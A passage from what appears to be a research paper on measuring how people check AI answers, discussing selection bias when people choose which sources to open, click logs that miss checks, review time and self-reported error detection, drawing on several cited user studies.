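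The comparison can mislead if people choose when to check. Suppose the same people open sources only for questions they can't answer. The questions with no source opened then include every question they can already answer. Using the average *k* for both sets gives a *v* of 0.17 where nobody checked and 0.38 where people did, instead of 0 and 0.50. Recording people's first answers and confidence before they see the AI's answer would reduce this problem. Making the sources available on a random half of the questions would avoid it, because the researcher could compare the two halves whether or not people opened the sources.

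Yazan and colleagues' regressions are the closest existing version of this test. More successful checking should raise accuracy both when the chatbot is right and when it is wrong, but visiting more websites did not raise it in either case. This result is compatible with the tree, since participants' searches may have failed, but it means that the number of pages someone opens can't be used as a measure of *v*.

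### Checks that leave no click

A person can open a source without checking successfully, as Recchia and colleagues' research experiment showed. A log can also miss checks that took place. If the log in the worked example detected only half of the checks, the questions with no recorded check would have a *v* of about 0.13 even though the tree was correct.

A log of which sources people open can miss the checking that would reveal an error. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI-written plans for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to be done within one. The researchers recorded how often people opened the sources, but the sources agreed with the faulty plans. People could find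 the error only by comparing the plan with the requirements on the same screen, which needed no click.

Review time was not a reliable substitute for records of actual checking. Half the participants first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences, then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more good plans unchanged (76%, compared with 61%) and more faulty ones (52%, compared with 39%). Youden's index was 0.24 for the faster group and 0.22 for the slower one. The comparison is loose because participants could also reject a good plan that didn't suit their tastes.

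Written explanations were more informative. After the experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it. People had named the error in their requests for changes in 72% of the cases where they said they had noticed it, but in no more than 4% of the cases where they said they had only suspected a problem or noticed nothing. They still accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error. Some may have noticed it and let it pass, while others may have claimed to have noticed it only after the researchers pointed it out.

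Jain and colleagues' most successful kind of help would be especially hard to study through clicks. It put the quotations on the screen, so a rater could compare a sentence with a quotation, find the mistake and leave no record except the time it took. Hiding each quotation until the rater clicks on it would create a record, but the extra effort could also discourage checking. Liu and colleagues tried asking people to think aloud in pilot tests, but unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervision increased the mental effort of the task.
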